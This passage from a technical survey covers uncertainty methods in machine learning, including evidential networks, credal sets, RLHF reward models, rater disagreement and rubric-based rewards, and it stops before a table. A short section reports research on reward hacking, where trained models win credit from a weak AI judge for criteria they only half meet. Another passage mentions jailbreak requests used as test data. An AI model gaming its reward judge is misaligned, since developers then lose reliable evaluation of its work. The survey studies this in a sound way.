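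Experts could read and dispute the links in a Bayesian network, whereas the weights in a neural network do not correspond to identifiable pieces of knowledge. Pearl has dismissed such systems as "just fitting a curve to data". But neural networks still use probability rather than one of its rivals. A standard neural classifier ends with a function called softmax, which converts its scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Users soon raised the old complaint that a single distribution cannot distinguish ignorance from a known even chance, and some of them returned to Dempster-Shafer theory to address it.

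### Evidence counts in neural networks

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax function with one that outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Let e be the evidence for a class and K the number of classes. The method adds 1 to each e and calls the total S:

S = (the sum of all the evidence) + K

belief in a class = e / S

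ignorance = K / S

probability of a class = (e + 1) / S

The beliefs and the ignorance sum to 1, like the masses in Dempster-Shafer theory. The numbers e + 1 also define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. This distribution narrows as the evidence increases.

Suppose a network sorts microscope images into three kinds of bacteria, Pseudomonas, E. coli and Klebsiella:

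| Evidence for each | S | Belief in each | Ignorance | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 93 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| 59, 19, 19 | 100 | 0.59, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |

The first two rows would have the same softmax probabilities, and so would the last two. The standard deviation of the probability of Pseudomonas is 0.20 in the third row and 0.05 in the fourth.

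The method keeps only part of Dempster-Shafer theory. Evidence can support one organism or none in particular, but not a pair. For example, E. coli and Klebsiella ferment lactose and Pseudomonas does not, so a finding that the bacteria ferment lactose supports the first two together. The network cannot record this. To get probabilities, it divides the support given to no particular organism equally among all the organisms, as Philippe Smets did.

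Sensoy and colleagues tested the idea by gradually rotating an image of the digit 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high probability each time. The evidential network gave lower class probabilities and much higher uncertainty beyond about 50 degrees. It was also better than several Bayesian neural networks at recognising images unlike those in its training data.

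### Do the counts measure ignorance?

The difficulty is that the training images come with the names of the bacteria but not with the right amount of ignorance. The network has to learn its counts by minimising a penalty. For each class, Sensoy and colleagues' penalty is the squared error of the probability plus its variance:

(y − p)² + p × (1 − p) / (S + 1)

where p is the probability of the class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the image shows Pseudomonas, the third row of the table has a total penalty of 0.33 and the fourth has 0.25. The probabilities are identical, so the network gains simply by claiming more evidence. Sensoy and colleagues added a second penalty on evidence for the wrong classes, which restrains this, but the amount of ignorance then depends partly on how heavily the developer weights that penalty.

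*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) used a coin to make the general argument. A program that minimises only the average error becomes completely certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, whether it has seen three heads in five tosses or 600 in 1,000. A proper scoring rule rewards an honest probability because outcomes eventually show how often the event happens, but no outcome shows how unsure the program should have been. Bengs and colleagues concluded that a program needs a prior to represent its own ignorance, and that the prior then influences how much ignorance it reports.

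Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in those proofs but reached a stronger conclusion. They showed that many evidential methods train the network towards a fixed target. In the simplest case, the target evidence for each class is its true probability divided by λ, the weight the developer gives to the second penalty. Suppose images of a certain kind show the three bacteria 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, respectively. If λ is 0.1, the target evidence is 6, 2 and 2, and the ignorance is 0.23. If λ is 0.01, the evidence is 60, 20 and 20, and the ignorance is 0.03. More training images would bring the network closer to the target but would not change the target. Sensoy and colleagues' version has no simple formula for the target, but the target is still fixed.

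Shen and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on different amounts of data. Accuracy rose with more data, while the reported lack of knowledge hardly changed. They concluded that the methods detect unfamiliar inputs but do not measure what the network has yet to learn. To fix this, they trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' answers. This worked better, but it lost much of the computational saving that had made evidential networks attractive.

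Defenders can reply that many uses need only a ranking. A laboratory that sends the strangest 5% of images to a specialist needs to know which images are stranger than others, not the absolute figures. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, who were critics themselves, agreed in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) that detecting unfamiliar data and choosing which examples to label next require only relative uncertainty.

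Recent papers mostly accept this narrower claim. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interprets the evidence as imaginary observations added to a Bayesian prior, but concedes that the uncertainty does not fall to zero even with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the critics' proofs and uses the method as a heuristic, stopping training early so that the distribution does not collapse to a point. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), the uncertainty of a new variant fell as the number of training images grew. This is encouraging, but the trend comes from one set of images, and the paper acknowledges that the variant shares the general limits of evidential methods.

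Practical results are mixed as well. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) describes an evidential program for locating objects in images, whose uncertainty estimates identified its own errors better than an ordinary detector's did, especially on unfamiliar kinds of images. However, nobody had recalibrated the ordinary detector. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a more basic fault. When a network produces no evidence for a training example, the signal that corrects its weights vanishes, so it cannot learn from the examples where its uncertainty is highest.

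An evidential network therefore represents a distribution over probabilities as well as a single distribution over the classes. Cheeseman had proposed this in 1985, using probability alone. The Dempster-Shafer terms are a convenience, and the critics' objection applies with or without them.

### Sets of distributions

A credal set, which departs further from ordinary probability, is a set of probability distributions, none of which the user regards as more likely than another. A statement's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that these distributions assign to it. A credal set can represent Pearl's example of patients with fevers and rashes, which a belief function could not, because it can contain every distribution that assigns each symptom a probability of 0.5.

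Every belief function corresponds to a credal set, which contains all the probability distributions that give each statement at least as much probability as its belief. Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, used this link to build language models that assign belief to sets of words. (A "random set" is a set chosen by chance, which is what a mass function describes.) A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. If it gives "baseball" and "basketball" 0.5 each after "Joe likes to play", the probabilities may reflect information that Joe likes both equally, or a lack of information about which he likes. In the second case, a random-set model could put all its mass on the pair.

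With 32,000 tokens there are 2^32,000 possible sets, so Mubashar and colleagues used only 8,000, each made up of similar tokens. They fine-tuned three models in both the ordinary and the random-set form. On multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 83.2% in the ordinary form to 89.6% in the random-set form for Llama 2, from 91.6% to 93.0% for Mistral, and from 87.6% to 91.8% for Phi-2.

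There is weaker evidence that the new models' outputs indicate ignorance. When the researchers paired a story with the wrong question, the average gap between upper and lower probability in the random-set Llama 2 rose from 0.13 to 0.28. But the ordinary model's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, also rose, from 0.39 to 0.90. Mubashar and colleagues did not compare their models with other ways of measuring uncertainty. The training target is also a problem because it is 1 for every set that contains the correct token and 0 for every other set. A model that fitted it perfectly would give each set its ordinary probability and leave no mass on pairs. Any mass left on pairs therefore comes from imperfect fitting, and the training does not make it match the model's ignorance.

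Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, obtained their sets more directly. They took small open models from 2024 and trained five adapters (small groups of weights added to a fixed model) for each, using the same data but different settings and samples. The combined model commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives it is higher than the highest probability any adapter gives any alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers it has not ruled out.

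If all five adapters give answer A 0.6 and answer B 0.4, the model returns only A. If three adapters give A 0.9 and the other two give it 0.15, the model returns both answers, because two adapters score B much higher. A's average is 0.6 in both cases, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them.

The models committed to an answer on 73–91% of multiple-choice questions, and 89–98% of those answers were right. They committed on 31–48% of questions about a passage of text, but on only 4–8% when the researchers replaced the passage with an unrelated one.

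The most useful comparison is between the credal method, which keeps five adapters separate, and the same adapters averaged into one distribution. Manchingal and colleagues excluded the 20% of questions on which each method was most uncertain. With Gemma, one of three models tested, the credal method answered 85.0% of the remaining questions correctly on one set, and the average answered 84.5%. On a second set, the average scored 92.0% and the credal method 91.5%. The credal method was better at detecting replaced passages on the second set. It scored 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the best result from the averaged adapters, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Qwen, another of the models, the averaged adapters were better at this. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from training five adapters, and keeping them separate helps mainly when they disagree.

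The rule has no threshold to tune, but the number of adapters has a similar effect, because adding an adapter can widen the gap between the lower and upper probabilities but never narrow it. All five adapters also share the original model's mistakes, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

Researchers have only begun to compare these methods on equal terms. Most earlier benchmarks each tested only one way of representing uncertainty. *probly* (2026) tests credal sets, distributions over distributions and two other approaches on the same tasks, and calls the comparison a first step.

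## Preference comparisons and rater disagreement in AI training

Developers can't check whether a chatbot's answer is helpful the way a laboratory test can check whether a network has identified bacteria correctly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they instead ask people to compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. This asks less of raters than MYCIN's builders asked of their specialists, who had to put numbers on their judgments. A reward model learns from many of the raters' choices to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

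### From choices to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how developers usually build a reward model. They take a language model and add a small component that outputs a single number. The most common type relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

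Only the difference between the scores matters, and equal scores give a probability of 0.5. When a rater chooses A, the penalty in training is

loss = −log P(A preferred to B)

where log is the natural logarithm. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by predicting the true share of the vote.

Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 70 prefer A. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts a 0.7 probability that a rater prefers A, which requires a score gap of log(70/30), or about 0.85. The loss is then 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a gap of 0 and 0.73 for a gap of 2. Because the gap is the logarithm of the odds, the model can also predict comparisons that nobody made. If A leads B by 0.85 and B leads C by 0.85, it predicts that 84% of raters would prefer A to C.

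Developers often reduce the votes to a majority label before training. A 70 to 30 vote then gets the same label as a unanimous one. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so the labels don't keep the gap at 0.85, the value that matches a 70 to 30 split.

### Three reasons for the same vote

Even if developers keep every vote, a gap of 0.85 does not show why the raters were split. They might all be unsure, each choosing A with a probability of 0.7. Or 70 might firmly prefer short answers and 30 long ones. The criterion might also be vague, with 70 raters taking "helpful" to mean informative and 30 taking it to mean reassuring.

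Asking the same people again would help separate these cases. An unsure rater who chooses independently each time, with 70/30 odds, repeats the first choice with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58.

| Why 70 of 100 raters chose A | Raters who repeat their choice | Effect of a clearer instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All are unsure | About 58 | Small |
| Two groups firmly disagree | Nearly all | Small |
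| They read "helpful" in two ways | Nearly all | The split may disappear |

Developers would want to treat these cases differently. A chatbot could ask users whether they want a short answer or a long one, but a vague criterion calls for better instructions to the raters. The reward model is the same in all three cases because it is trained only on the 70–30 split. This is a version of the problem that led people to Dempster-Shafer theory, where one number could mean either ignorance or balanced evidence. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the datasets do not reliably record who cast each vote, so developers often cannot investigate afterwards.

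In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" but only 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better", so many of the slight preferences were apparently close to guesses.

### The hidden voting rule

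Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed how a Bradley-Terry model handles votes that mix several points of view. They use "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They proved that with enough votes, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, the model ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average share of the vote an answer wins against the others.

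This can give the highest score to an answer other than the majority's favorite. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of the vote against each of the others. Answer B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the model scores B highest. The fitted model also predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do. The majority could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which illustrates the paper's warning that raters may gain from misreporting their preferences.

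Votes also don't record how much a choice matters. In an example from the paper, a chatbot advises students on college applications, and most of its users come from well-off families who would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning a grant leaves 80% of the students 1 point worse off and the other 20% 20 points better off. The average student gains 3.2 points, but the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that omits the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes.

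Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with benefits between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number β that sets how decisive people are. If β is 5, a user prefers the best possible answer to the worst in 99% of comparisons. When each user supplies one comparison, every training method can fall short by a factor of about 2.5 in average benefit for some populations. RLHF normally must also keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, and its worst case can then grow exponentially with β. A rival method that looks for answers no alternative can beat in a vote avoids this extra loss. These limits are for the least favourable populations, and real users may be much easier to satisfy.

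### Taste, ambiguity and inconsistency

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

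The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair. Answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous requests contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer to 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in taste or interpretation, which more careful raters would not remove.

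A Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote should at least give these pairs smaller score gaps. But when Zhang and colleagues used small gaps to pick out new pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, they did slightly worse than chance, even though the model had learned which answer usually wins.

Other evidence suggests that some votes reflect no opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and found 44 cases in which one person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to mistakes in the task, and 1 to a real but unsettled preference. They selected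 the cases for inconsistency, so these proportions do not show how common each problem is in the whole dataset.

They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

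These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. A consistency check also cannot detect a vague criterion, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass.

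### Grades and ties

The easiest way to learn more from a rater is to ask how much better one answer is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the team behind Meta's Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, then treated the top two as equal and discarded the rest. They propose to keep every grade and to tell raters what it means. "Slightly better", for example, would mean that 75% of people would prefer this answer. If Z is the number attached to the grade and P is the model's probability for the same answer, the loss becomes

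loss = −Z × log P − (1 − Z) × log(1 − P)

A grade of 0.75 pulls the score gap towards log 3, or 1.1, and a tie, which counts as 0.5, pulls it towards zero.

Grades reduce the noise in the labels. If 70% of people prefer A, single votes of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of 0.46. Raters using grades might instead call A slightly better (0.75) 80% of the time and report a tie (0.5) otherwise. Their labels would have the same average, 0.7, but a standard deviation of only 0.10. This works if raters' guesses about other people's preferences are right on average, which is a strong assumption. In the experiments, finer grades produced more accurate reward models, including on unfamiliar data, and adding a certain share of ties also helped.

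The Bradley-Terry formula assigns no probability to a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two older extensions that do. One, the Rao-Kupper model, subtracts a fixed amount from each answer's lead before calculating its chance of winning. If that amount is 0.4 and A leads by 0.85, A has a 61% chance of winning, B has a 22% chance, and the chance of a tie is 17%. A tie can still mean either that the answers are equally good or that the rater cannot judge them.

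Grades describe how strongly a rater prefers one answer, and developers disagree about what to do with weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" choices in its tests because the others were so unstable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps slight preferences but uses a version of the loss that gives strong ones more weight. It cites earlier tests in which this version worked better than the ordinary loss.

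### Soft labels

A soft label is a distribution over answers instead of a single answer. Developers can make one by counting votes, so 70 votes for answer A and 30 for answer B become 0.7 for A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models trained on soft labels and majority labels from MultiPref. On one benchmark, the model trained on majority labels was more accurate (75.9% against 71.7%). On another, it was less accurate (57.1% against 59.3%) and had a Brier score of 0.295, compared with 0.236 for soft labels, where lower is better. A model that always predicted 0.5 would score 0.25, so training on majority labels had made the reward model badly overconfident.

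Another way to get soft labels is to ask each person for probabilities, as the builders of expert systems did. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) tried this with small photographs from ten categories. Each person gave the most probable category and its probability, did the same for a second category if they wished, and marked any they thought impossible. Someone might answer "cat, 70%" and "dog, 20%" and rule out six others. The researchers could then spread the remaining 10% over the two categories left. Models trained on these labels performed about as well as models trained on the votes of many more people, although each judgment took much longer.

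Raters who state probabilities record their own doubt. A hundred raters who each report 0.7 for A produce different data from 70 who report 1 and 30 who report 0. But Liu and colleagues showed that a Bradley-Terry model's expected loss depends only on the average label, so the model learns the same score gap of 0.85 from both groups. Stating probabilities takes extra effort and can make the average more precise, but developers need a different kind of model to separate doubt from disagreement.

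### Models of rater error

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining the judgments of people who make different mistakes. It estimates a table for each rater showing how often they give each label when a particular answer is correct. The method commonly starts by treating the majority vote as correct and estimating the tables from it. It then uses the tables and Bayes' theorem to recalculate which answers are probably correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

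Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two others, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (40/60)², or 4 to 1, even though most of the raters chose B. This is the simple Bayes calculation with raters in place of symptoms. It assumes that raters make errors independently, so it treats two raters' choices as separate evidence even when both come from the same misunderstanding.

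Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this method to MultiPref, which has 227 raters, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. They trained chatbots directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Llama 3 8B's win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On a benchmark of harder requests, its win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but that of another chatbot trained the same way fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

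The method also classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and Huang and colleagues left ties out of training. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from dropping doubtful pairs. When they instead removed the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence, Llama's two scores rose only to 36.1% and 45.2%, so the reliability estimates probably also helped. Their results on HelpSteer2 reveal less about individual raters because that dataset does not identify them, and the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a substitute.

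A model of rater error requires no extra work from each rater, but developers need several ratings for each pair of answers and a record of who gave them. The model treats disagreement as mistakes about a correct answer, so if 70 raters prefer short answers and 30 prefer long ones, it may wrongly label the 30 as unreliable.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates the reliability of each comparison, so it does not need the raters' identities. A weight of 1 means that the label matches the true preference, 0 means that it is the opposite, and one half fits a genuine tie. Because every label has its own unknown weight, the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable.

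### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version the distribution is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The spread is supposed to show how much an answer's score varies with the hidden context. Raters do nothing new.

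They tested the idea on a dataset that mixed comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, without labelling which were which for the reward model. They gave the model pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A cautious version judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution. The table shows the results for a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores instead of using a normal distribution.

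| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness votes only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness votes only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all votes | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using a distribution helped only once the researchers also scored answers cautiously, penalising those with a wide spread, such as answers that are helpful but dangerous.

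Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model on every rater's vote, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. The table compares this model with Bradley-Terry models on accuracy and on detecting pairs that strongly divided raters, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
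|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |

The new model was no better at predicting choices. It was better at detecting disagreement, though a score of 0.62 still leaves many errors.

Fang and colleagues identified a basic difficulty with these models, which is that votes alone cannot determine the scale of the means and spreads. Doubling every mean and every spread changes none of the predictions. For example, a 70% preference for A requires the difference in means to be 0.52 times the combined spread, so a difference of 1 with a spread of 1.9 fits as well as a difference of 2 with a spread of 3.8.

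Their solution adds two coarse judgments of each answer, whether it passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer passes the low one with probability 0.84 and the high one with probability 0.5, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the probability of passing the low one is 0.6 instead, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 4.

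With these extra labels, accuracy on the first benchmark was 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for the same type of model without them and 71.7% for the Bradley-Terry model with soft labels. On the second benchmark it was 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%. Another AI system, rather than the raters, supplied the extra labels in this test, so part of the gain may come from information about good answers that system had already picked up in training.

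*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single distribution with a set of reward models, each with a consistent point of view. If 70% of raters prefer A, models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. This method suits groups that firmly disagree, and it does not require knowing who the raters are. But if the raters were all unsure, the method would wrongly represent them as opposing camps. A wide spread in a single distribution is also ambiguous, because hidden context includes both a rater's changing mood and lasting differences between people.

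### The case for the simple model

Developers still have good reasons to keep the Bradley-Terry model. A rater needs only one click for each pair, so a fixed budget covers many labels, and the loss takes one line of code. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the model normally ranks answers by their average benefit. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably rest on stable preferences.

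Developers can also remove disputed cases. *Omni-Reward* (2025) discarded 15% of its samples because raters could not agree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to pick up superficial features, such as text format, and that carefully checked data improved results on every benchmark. Filtering makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it leaves the reward model without examples of questions that divide people.

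The strongest argument is that developers can test the model on choices they kept out of training. Nobody could check a specialist's 0.8 for one of MYCIN's rules so directly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the simple model did as well on this test as the more elaborate one. But the test measures only how well a model predicts votes. If 70 of 100 new raters choose A, a prediction of 0.7 is exactly right whether they were unsure, firmly divided or reading the criterion in different ways. To find out which, developers would need a different kind of data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters a few items twice, which costs little and would separate hesitation from firm disagreement.

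## Rubric points and stated confidence in AI training

A rubric is a list of criteria that experts write in advance, each worth a number of points. It records reasons for preferring an answer, which a vote between two chatbot answers does not. An AI model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. Developers use the totals to compare models and as rewards in training.

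### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests how well chatbots answer health questions. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria, and 262 physicians took part in the project.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults, and the judge answers yes or no for each one separately. In an invented example, a user's father has chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and −6 for stating a definite diagnosis. An answer that advises an ambulance and states a definite diagnosis, but doesn't ask when the pain began, gets 4 points out of a possible 15, or 0.27. The final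 result is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

The judge, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, which is a modest standard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases in which at least two had decided whether an answer met a criterion. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might help a little, but most of the disagreement was specific to the case, and nothing the researchers measured explained it.

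### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Because rubrics written by experts are scarce, they had another AI model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. In the simplest version, the reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

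In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when a judge rated each training answer from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer. It scored 35.9% when trained with AI-written rubrics and 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians.

HealthBench grades by rubric, which favours models trained with rubrics. But this training also improved results on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% relative to training on simple ratings, so the models had learned more than how to satisfy a rubric.

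### One fault counted twice

Rubric points resemble MYCIN's certainty factors, although none of these papers makes the comparison. In both, someone assigns each item one number, and a fixed rule combines the numbers whatever else is true. The numbers can also be hard to justify. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no clear reason for ranking one element above another, and MYCIN's specialists had mostly just chosen 0.8 or 0.2.

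Overlapping items cause problems in both methods. One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions asks how much bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer is about 150. The table lists shortened versions of the criteria, with the weight the researchers gave each type in training. They phrased pitfall criteria positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the pitfall.

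| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the acidity reading | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 |

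The third and last criteria largely overlap. Suppose one answer recommends the right dose but never says why a larger one would be dangerous. It loses the points for both criteria and scores 3.7/5.3, or 0.70. A second answer explains the danger but recommends 300, twice the right dose. It loses only 1.0 and scores 0.81. If a single criterion worth 0.9 replaced the two, the scores would be 0.80 and 0.78, and the answer with the right dose would score higher.

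MYCIN's parallel formula at least gave a second piece of favourable evidence less effect than it would have had alone. Rubric points are added together, so the second criterion counts in full.

Rubric writers know about the problem. The guidelines in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) warn against punishing the same error several times. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes removing a criterion to see whether this changes what the rubric evaluates or only how many points it awards. Removing the last criterion from the bicarbonate rubric would change little except the points.

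### Where the comparison fails

A certainty factor was supposed to describe how much a piece of evidence changes belief, whereas rubric points can express how much something matters. A physician who gives 10 points for advising an ambulance may mean that leaving it out would be a serious failure. MYCIN's experts sometimes mixed strength of evidence with importance, as when they gave Pseudomonas extra weight because it was dangerous to miss.

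The difference affects what counts as double counting. If two symptoms nearly always occur together, the second adds little evidence of a disease. But if answers that give the right dose nearly always give the right timing too, both still matter to the patient, so it is reasonable to award points for each. Two criteria can therefore be correlated without either being redundant. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has an AI model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, deletes only exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria because agreement between the roles may be a sign that the point is important.

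The comparison also fails because developers can check rubric totals against other judgments of the whole answer. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on individual criteria correlated at 0.31 to 0.55 with a verdict on whether to accept the report.

Such a check can expose a bad reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a rubric and had three stronger AI judges examine the answers. When a weak judge graded answers during training on medical tasks, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. For example, the weak judge might accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

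A better training judge cut this share to between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, probably because most criteria rewarded including something. These checks rely on other AI models' judgments, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with patient outcomes.

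### Testing other weights

Several teams have kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only the weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of weighting criteria on six sets of answer pairs for which the better answer was known. The team's own method uses an AI model to compare the importance of every pair of criteria, in both orders. If the method treats "more important" as twice as important, and A is more important than B and C, which are equally important, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

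Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, focus on overlap between rubric criteria. They compare the problem to that of a physician who orders two blood tests for inflammation and must not count the results as independent evidence. Their method gives less weight to criteria that tend to produce the same verdict. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8, a third is uncorrelated with both, and all three have the same variance, the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The overlapping pair then counts as 1.5 criteria instead of 2.

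The table shows how often each kind of weighting picked the better answer. The first column of results comes from Yang and colleagues, and the other two come from Shen and colleagues.

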